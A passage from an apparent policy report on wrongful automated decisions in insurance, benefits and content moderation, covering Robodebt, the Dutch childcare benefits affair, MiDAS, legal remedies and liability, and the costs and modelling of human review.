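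A very high reversal rate is still a warning. Insurers reversed about 17% of all skilled nursing denials on appeal, so even if every unappealed denial was correct, a substantial share of these patients had to appeal to get care. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A company that reverses nearly all its appealed denials should find out what its first reviewers are doing differently from the reviewers who handle appeals.

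### The nH Predict and Cigna cases

Half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the program's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage. The complaint put the program's error rate at 90%, on the grounds that patients won more than 90% of appeals, which is the mistaken inference described above. A high reversal rate can support the claim that something was wrong with the denials, but it doesn't show that the program was wrong 90% of the time.

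UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode the state laws behind them, but let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends on who made them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors, and what its internal AI review board found. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. This division is sensible because a care coordinator's performance targets may show more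 about her freedom to disagree with the tool than the code would. But the documents come late for the patients. Under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case will not be ready for trial until December 2027, four years after it began.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software picked out claims in which the test didn't match the diagnosis, and that the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In one internal document, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Many of the tests cost a few hundred dollars, and a patient may reasonably decide to pay a $200 bill rather than spend hours on the phone disputing it.

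Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it affected payment for tests patients had already received, not their access to care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the practice to continue.

Several states now require a clinician to make these decisions. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Washington, Texas and Arizona also prohibit denials by AI alone, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. These laws would stop an insurer from denying care without a clinician, but a clinician who approves denials in batches could satisfy a law that requires only a signature. Federal law also prevents most state insurance rules from applying to Medicare Advantage.

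### Results from the WISeR pilot

Medicare's own insurance has traditionally required prior authorisation for few services. In six states, WISeR extended the requirement on 1 January 2026 to 13 more services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The government had a reason to look more closely at some of them, such as skin substitutes, on which Medicare's spending had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

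A clinician must review every denial in the pilot. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after a doctor at the contractor has reviewed them. This suggests that the doctors approve more than half of the requests that don't pass at first, although some of the increase may come from documents that arrive later.

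The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves on claims it doesn't pay. They lose their share for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which is meant to discourage wrong denials. But if patients overturned only 8% of wrong denials, the rate at the benefits agency, a contractor would keep its share for the other 92%. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF.

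Appealing is also harder than in Medicare Advantage. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, but can't formally appeal until they have treated the patient, billed Medicare and had the claim refused. This means someone has to risk the cost of the treatment before an appeal is possible.

EFF found that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks. Neither finding shows how many denials were wrong. Contractors told CMS that many of the delays came from a rushed start.

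The first study of the pilot's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't fall significantly, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

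The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Appeals can't settle this either, since a patient has no denial to challenge if the doctor gives up on a treatment because of the paperwork.

### Appeals on online platforms

Appealing is much easier on social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain why and say whether it used automation. Except on the smallest platforms, the user has at least six months to complain for free, and software alone can't decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

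The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024, and that platforms had reversed roughly 30% of them. Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The platforms' reversal rate of 30%, far below the 80.7% in Medicare Advantage, doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes. When a complaint takes only a minute, more people with weak cases file one, which lowers the reversal rate even as more errors are corrected. The outside bodies' higher rate is skewed the other way, since only determined users get that far. Users challenge almost none of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make each year.

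Appeals against content moderation decisions usually test whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. Abiri argues that court-like procedures, such as Meta's Oversight Board, can make moderation less arbitrary but don't justify the company's power to write the rules. A user who wins gets her post back, but the filter that removed it may keep removing similar posts by other people.

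## Remedies once an output is found to be wrong

Suppose the shop worker wins her appeal and the benefits agency accepts that she owes nothing. By then, it has already deducted £400 from her payments and passed the debt to a collection company, and she has borrowed money to pay her rent. Cancelling the finding undoes only part of the harm, so she may need several remedies.

### Remedies for one person

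The agency could have avoided much of the damage by suspending the deductions when she appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which examined an Australian programme that unlawfully pursued benefit claimants, recommended that staff not start or continue collecting a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. Suspension helps less when a person is asking for something new. If the agency wrongly refuses a first claim, suspending the refusal gives the claimant no money, so they would need a temporary payment.

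Reversing the finding removes the legal reason for taking her money. The agency should also state that she never owed the debt. If the agency only writes it off, her file may still suggest that she was overpaid, and the next system that uses the file could score her as a risk.

If someone loses £400 because of a wrong decision and borrows to cover it, a refund with interest restores the £400 but doesn't cover the cost of her loan. Lost status is often harder to restore than lost money. Although a company can unblock a driver's account in minutes, it can't easily offer a rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds.

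The agency also has to correct what it told others. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally act on a request to correct inaccurate data within one month. It must also tell everyone it gave the data to of the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the US, companies that sell background checks normally have 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. A correction won't undo decisions that others have already made. If a lender has refused the shop worker a loan because of the false debt, someone must ask it to decide again.

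Compensation can cover the remaining harm, such as the interest on her loan, her distress or an illness. She usually has to prove the loss and its connection to the decision, which is much easier for a bank charge than for months of anxiety. Payment cannot reverse a death or give a parent back the years a child spent in care.

### Remedies for a shared flaw

Now suppose the payroll company misdated wages for 3,000 claimants, and the agency wrongly told all of them that they owed money. If appeals again correct 8% of wrong findings, they will fix only 240 of these. The agency should take these steps without waiting for the others to complain:

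1. Pause letters and deductions in cases that might share the flaw.
2. Find the cause, which could lie in the data, the model, a rule or the instructions to caseworkers.
3. Search past decisions for everyone affected, including people who have paid in full or left the benefit.
4. Reopen those cases and decide them again with the correct information.
5. Tell people what went wrong, what they will receive and how to dispute the new result.
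6. Fix the system, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Before restarting, test it on old cases that it got right as well as those it got wrong, because a repair can introduce new errors.

The search is possible only if the agency has kept the right records for each decision:

- **The inputs as they stood at the time.** If the payroll company has since corrected its dates, the current database will no longer show why the finding was wrong.
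- **The version of the model**, with its settings and any written instructions.
- **The output**, including the score and the reason the caseworker saw.
- **The reviewer's action**, including which documents she opened and what she changed.

The agency also needs a list of everyone who received the result. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. Robodebt ran for more than four years, so an agency with only six months of logs could have identified only a fraction of the people it had harmed. Keeping personal data longer creates a privacy risk, but a reasonable minimum would be the period in which someone can still bring a claim.

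### Orders to delete a model

Withdrawing a model stops its use, but the owner can keep it and use it again later. Regulators sometimes go further and order a company to delete a model it built from data it had no right to use.

A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photographs, along with the photographs. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose software compared shoppers with images of suspected shoplifters. Staff had followed, searched or accused people whom the software wrongly matched. The FTC banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any models developed from them. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that national authorities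 could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

Deleting a model helps most when the company would otherwise profit from data it misused, or when the model would keep producing errors because of that data. It does nothing for a shopper whom staff have already thrown out of a store. It would not have helped much with Robodebt, because the flaw was a simple calculation that anyone could recreate. Deleting a model too early can destroy the evidence needed to find the people it harmed, so a deletion order should first require the company to preserve its decision records.

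Deleting a large general-purpose model can be a disproportionate remedy. If a company trained one on billions of documents and used a small fraction of them unlawfully, deletion would seriously disrupt people who use the model for other purposes. Retraining the model or limiting its use may be better in that case, though both leave the company with some of the benefit of the unlawful use.

### Robodebt

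Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported to Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. If she didn't explain the difference, the government declared a debt.

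The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). These figures count debts with no lawful basis, but some of the people might have owed something if officials had calculated the debts from their real fortnightly pay.

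Officials had many chances to stop averaging. Government lawyers had raised doubts about it in late 2014, before the scheme began. A tribunal repeatedly rejected the method in individual appeals, but the government kept using it on everyone else. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept raising debts by averaging alone for nearly three more years. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, which would let one person's appeal lead to a wider correction.

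The government refunded people fairly quickly once it gave up the method. By the time it settled the first class action, it had repaid A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. It covered only interest, and about half of the victims would have received less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

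The judge in 2021 considered the negligence claims weak and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, nearly five times the original settlement, and Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Without the documents, the victims would probably have received only the interest.

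Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. It also goes to some people who got nothing in 2021:

| Claimant | What they can receive |
|---|---|
| Paid some or all of an unlawful debt, or paid more than a recalculated debt | A$1,750, without proof of further loss |
| Paid nothing, or no more than a recalculated debt | A$1,000, with proof that the unlawful debt caused them loss |
| Anyone in these groups who chooses individual assessment | Proven economic loss, up to A$20,000 for non-economic loss, up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, and any aggravated damages |
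| Someone close to a person whose death the debt contributed to, who became mentally ill as a result | Individual assessment |

People still get nothing if they received a Robodebt letter and then supplied income details that officials used to calculate their debt. Beach wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

About 125,000 people registered for compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of the 433,000. The government knew how to reach many eligible people because it had sent them notices, but they still had to register by 15 May 2026. Paying A$1,750 automatically to all 381,000 people who had handed over money would have cost A$667 million, more than the compensation fund held. Requiring registration kept the cost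 down but left out people who missed the letter or couldn't face another form. Any money left in the fund goes back to the government.

Fixed payments to robodebt victims should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October. Payments after individual assessment should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Because compensation could have reduced some victims' benefits, the government is exempting it from income tests and tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. It is also exempting the compensation from the schemes through which it recovers public money, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

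SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

Australia is using a similar process for unlawful benefit suspensions. In October 2026 it invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

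### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Officials applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a statistical risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why the model had selected the high-risk files they received.

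Human review gave parents little protection because the reviewers had no explanation of the score and applied the same harsh rule. The highest administrative court accepted that rule until October 2019, so appeals often failed too. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and can also get debt relief and claim for further losses. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents. By autumn 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is somewhat under €300,000 per recognised parent, though the budget also covers administration and help for children.

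The remedy may itself have produced many errors. Seven sources involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received victim status and €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The finance ministry did not expressly deny this, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It doesn't plan to recover the money.

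If NRC's figure is right, the mistaken payments cost at least €600 million. A generous fixed payment can still be defensible, because demanding proof from people the state wrongly called fraudsters would repeat part of the injury. But at €30,000 each, mistakes were expensive, and real victims had to wait in the queue. Robodebt's administrators could use debt records to identify people who had paid unlawful debts, and offered them a much smaller sum without further proof.

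Dutch officials had finished almost all the full assessments before 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report. Many parents are still waiting on claims for further losses, which are taking longer. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, one of the organisations that handle these claims, completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the target of an offer to every eligible parent by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of about 10,000 claims, which would take until about the middle of 2029 to clear at the current pace. Parents there wait 180 days before anyone starts on their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions,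 *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the Dutch government sent parliament a bill in October setting clearer steps and deadlines for the help parents get from local councils. The state's liability is also still growing. According to van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026.

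### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a person's pay over weeks they had not worked, much as Robodebt did. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

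The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. It found that 93% of about 22,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 31,000 findings in which staff had taken some part. These rates imply roughly 21,000 and 14,000 errors. Most accounts say about 40,000 people were falsely accused in total.

The lower error rate in cases that staff handled suggests that they prevented some false accusations, although those cases may also have been of a different kind. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for a process that accuses people of fraud. Even with staff added to MiDAS, its automatic fraud findings still needed to be withdrawn.

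By 2017 the agency had refunded about US$21 million. The refunds did not compensate people for losing their homes or credit, or for going bankrupt. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. Divided among 40,000 people, the settlement would come to US$500 each before legal fees, though only some of them qualified.

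### What carries over to current AI

These were largely rule-based or simpler statistical systems, and none was a modern language model. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, most of MiDAS's errors came from rules about mismatches and missing replies, and the Dutch model only chose files for a person to check. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often current AI makes mistakes, but better evidence of the effects of three practices that a more accurate model would not prevent: putting the burden of proof on the people an organisation accuses, collecting money before they can answer, and treating each successful appeal as an isolated case.

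Finding everyone affected by an error may be harder with current AI than it was with Robodebt, whose administrators could search for every debt that relied on averaging. If a benefits agency uses a language model to read claimants' letters, the model might misread one explanation of late wages but correctly read a nearly identical one, and it might give a different answer if run again. No database field will mark the errors. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the agency may be unable to reproduce them, which makes it even more important to keep the original input and output.

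Current AI can also make reopening cases cheaper. Having caseworkers recheck 80,000 old findings would cost the benefits agency £1.2 million. A newer model could read all the files first and select those that seem to contain an explanation of late wages. The agency would still need to check a random sample of the rest, because two models can make the same mistakes. Yorke's eight setups, for example, gave many of the same wrong labels.

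### Who pays for a wrong output

In all three cases the public body that used the system, and so the taxpayer, paid most of the cost. Making the organisation pay is usually the right starting point, because it chose the system, set the workload and decided what would happen to people who didn't reply. It can also spread the cost more easily than a claimant can.

Software vendors often limit their liability by contract, so the deploying organisation may be unable to recover its losses from them. These limits make some sense when the organisation wrote the rule, but less when the vendor's model was defective and the organisation couldn't inspect it. The organisation can negotiate the limits before it buys, as Utah did when it barred Nolla from using Nolla's terms of service to avoid liability.

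Individual reviewers rarely pay compensation, because employers are generally liable for what staff do in the course of their work. The Robodebt claim named five senior officials as possible wrongdoers, but the Commonwealth was the only defendant. Beach thought its liability for the officials' conduct would not have been difficult to establish. A caseworker can still lose her job over an error, even if she had only 30 seconds for each file.

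A fine doesn't compensate the victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data, and the money went from one part of the state to another. The Uber fine also goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately.

### Liability rules in the EU

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation, including an unlawful automated decision. They must show actual damage, but it doesn't have to be serious. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data is liable unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. A vendor that only processes data on that organisation's behalf is liable if it broke its own legal duties or went against the organisation's instructions.

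The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

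Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, the company can't cite the doctor's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. The shop worker couldn't use it to recover her £400, and a rejected job applicant couldn't use it to claim lost wages.

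In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases. People with purely financial losses must therefore rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or national rules on negligence and public bodies.

### Liability rules in the US

The US has no general federal law on liability for AI decisions. Claimants use older laws on discrimination, contracts, credit reports, defective products and medical negligence, and the result can depend heavily on the state and the type of defendant. The Michigan ruling mattered because governments are often immune from claims for damages.

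Discrimination law may pose a greater risk to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including age and race. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

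Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

### Better design or defensive approval

Supporters of liability argue that organisations will design better systems if they have to pay for their mistakes. The argument is sound, but the strength of the incentive depends on how many victims get paid. The table gives the benefits agency's annual costs, counting staff time, uncollected debts and £2,000 for each victim it compensates.

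| Victims compensated | No review | Review the riskiest 20,000 | Review all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £386,000 | £1.98 million |
| 8% | £640,000 | £757,000 | £2.24 million |
| All | £8 million | £5.03 million | £5.18 million |

If only 8% of victims receive compensation, the agency still saves money by reviewing nothing. Once it has to compensate more than about 11.5% of them, its cheapest choice is to review the riskiest findings. Reopening cases automatically therefore helps the people affected and also makes the agency pay for errors that nobody appealed. Larger payments to the few who do claim could give the agency a similar incentive, but would leave the other victims with nothing.

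Critics reply that liability makes people protect themselves instead of improving their decisions. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are false, and that could lead to more unnecessary tests. At a benefits agency, fear of liability could lead caseworkers to approve whatever the system proposes and managers to collect signatures for use in court.

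The risk of worthless signatures is greatest when liability falls on the reviewer, or when a signature is enough to escape it. An organisation that must pay for a wrong result regardless of who signed gains little from such a signature, and has more reason to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, give them enough time and withdraw a bad system. It may also stop offering a useful service if the possible payments are too large, so strict liability fits best where the organisation can estimate and reduce its errors. Personal penalties make sense for officials who knowingly continue an unlawful scheme, but not for caseworkers who miss an error under conditions they didn't set.

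### Matching harms to remedies

| Harm | Remedy | Time limit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions or a lost service during a dispute | Suspend the decision or make temporary payments | At once, though many laws set no deadline | Proof that a dispute is pending |
| Money wrongly taken | Reverse the decision and refund the money with interest | Varies by country and type of claim | Payment history and a corrected calculation |
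| False information passed to others | Correct it and tell every recipient | Normally one month under the GDPR, and 30 days for US background checks | The correct data and a list of recipients |
| Lost job, home or place | Restore it if still available, otherwise compensate | Ideally before someone else takes it; legal deadlines vary | Proof that a correct decision would probably have gone the other way |
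| Injury or illness | Compensation | Three years under the EU product directive, from when the person should have known of the harm, the defect and who was responsible | Medical records and a link to the output |
| The same error in many cases | Pause the system, reopen every affected case and repair or withdraw the system | From discovery, while the logs still exist | Inputs, model version, outputs and reviewers' actions |
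| A model built on unlawfully used data | Delete it after preserving evidence for victims | The date set in the order | Records of the training data and of models derived from it |

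## What review costs

An agency that must compensate everyone it wrongs has a good reason to pay for human review. But besides adding to the wage bill, review delays decisions, introduces mistakes and tires the reviewers. It may even erode the skills they need to do it well.

### Time, delay, false overturns and strain

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to count. At £45 an hour, checking every finding costs the benefits agency £1.5 million a year.

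The harm from delay depends on the decision under review. While an overpayment finding is pending review by a caseworker, the claimant keeps her money and the agency loses a little interest. But someone whose new claim for benefits is in the same queue may have nothing to live on.

False overturns cost the agency £500 each, or £480,000 a year if it reviews everything. That is almost a third of the wage bill, but it is easy to overlook because a claimant who keeps an overpayment has no reason to report the mistake.

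The strain on reviewers is harder to price. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Some of the doctors found its alert sound disturbing, and false alarms could be exhausting.

An employer may not notice that reviewers are under strain until one leaves. Suppose the agency has five reviewers, and each has 1,400 hours a year to read files, excluding leave, training and meetings. If one quits and the job stays vacant for three months, the agency loses 350 hours, or 1,050 reviews. If those reviews had covered its riskiest findings, they would have caught about 88 errors and saved claimants £176,000.

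### Loss of skill

People who use software every day may get worse at working without it. A caseworker who can no longer calculate an overpayment by hand will find it hard to tell when the system has miscalculated one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

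The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had begun using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

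The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to use AI or not. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result.

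The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered both rates. Doctors working without AI found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

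*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found only this study with direct evidence of lost skill. The Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, found no such loss. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they gave it up. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but neither their detection rate nor that of experienced doctors changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

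The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help the benefits agency much, because its caseworkers use the system all the time and need their own skills as soon as it fails. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and all the doctors had gained months of practice by then. It is therefore plausible that using AI reduces skill, but nobody can yet say by how much.

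### More cases than hours

A team can review every case properly only if it has enough hours. The share of the work it can do is

coverage = reviewer hours available ÷ (number of cases × hours needed per case)

The agency's five reviewers together have 7,000 hours a year. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 100,000 findings would take about 33,300 hours, so the agency can either review 21% of them properly or spend 4.2 minutes on each.

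Comparing these options requires an assumption about how quickly reviewers find errors. A common one is that the chance of having found an error after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error if the reviewer keeps looking. On this curve, the early minutes find more errors than the later ones. A catch rate of 60% in 20 minutes implies that κ is about 21.8 minutes. In 4.2 minutes, caseworkers would then catch only 17.5% of errors.

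| | 4.2 minutes on all 100,000 | 20 minutes on the riskiest 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 700 | 1,680 |
| False overturns | 960 | 172 |
| Staff cost | £315,000 | £300,000 |
| Net gain | £605,000 | £2.97 million |

If quick reviews still wrongly overturn 1% of correct findings, they add more mistakes than they remove. But they produce a net gain, because a wrong finding does four times as much harm as overturning a correct one.

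Any spare review time should also go to the risky findings. After a caseworker has spent 20 minutes on a risky finding without spotting an error, there is still about a 6% chance that it is wrong, which is four times the risk for a "safe" finding that nobody has reviewed.

The result depends on how many more errors reviewers catch as they spend longer on each case. If most errors are late wage payments that a caseworker sees as soon as she opens the payslip, she might catch nearly all of them in four minutes. The agency could measure this by timing its reviewers on cases with planted errors.

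Even the better plan uses 95% of the team's hours, so it leaves little room for the caseload to grow. If the system flagged 22,000 risky findings instead of 20,000, the backlog of unread files would grow by about 1,000 a year.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows why hiring may not keep up when anyone can submit work for review. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staffing by a fixed number of people, the workload eventually exceeds the staff's capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling a team that otherwise stays the same size delays that point by only 2.6 years. Patent offices may already face this problem. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

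A benefits agency is in a better position, because it controls how many findings its own system proposes. But it can't control how many appeals arrive, and claimants can now use AI to write them.

### How long a reviewer should check

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that the time AI saves means little without a count of the errors it lets through. Its example is the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once and saved 44 seconds but spent two minutes bandaging his throat. The paper also works out how long a reviewer should spend checking an AI's draft.

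The model uses the detection curve above. Let q be the chance that a draft is wrong, R the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs people later. The best checking time is

κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

If the initial risk of error, q, is below the threshold q†, checking isn't worthwhile. Above it, each minute without finding an error lowers the remaining risk, so the next minute is worth less. The reviewer should stop when the remaining risk falls to q†, because another minute would then cost more than it is expected to save. This threshold is the same however error-prone the system was to begin with.

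A better system therefore first saves checking time and only later reduces escaped errors. At the benefits agency, £2,000 of harm equals 2,667 minutes of a caseworker's time. If repairs take almost no time, q† is about 0.82%:

| System's error rate | Best checking time | Findings that are wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34.6 minutes | 0.82% |
| 2% | 19.5 minutes | 0.82% |
| 1% | 4.4 minutes | 0.82% |
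| 0.4% | None | 0.40% |

Claimants would gain nothing from a system that made a quarter as many errors, because the whole benefit would go to the agency as saved staff time. They would gain only once the system was so accurate that checking its decisions was no longer worthwhile.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- Detection follows the curve.
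- A repaired draft is sound.
- The reviewer knows the system's true error rate and minimises everyone's total time, including time that other people lose to escaped errors.
- The reviewer decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop on finding an error.

The fourth assumption is the least realistic for the agency, because claimants bear the harm from uncaught errors. The model also leaves out false overturns, and including them would raise the threshold.

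Dropping the last assumption changes the result slightly. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, slightly more drafts are still wrong after checking when the system is better. The share is 0.84% when the system errs 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time. With other detection curves, this share also changes as the system improves.

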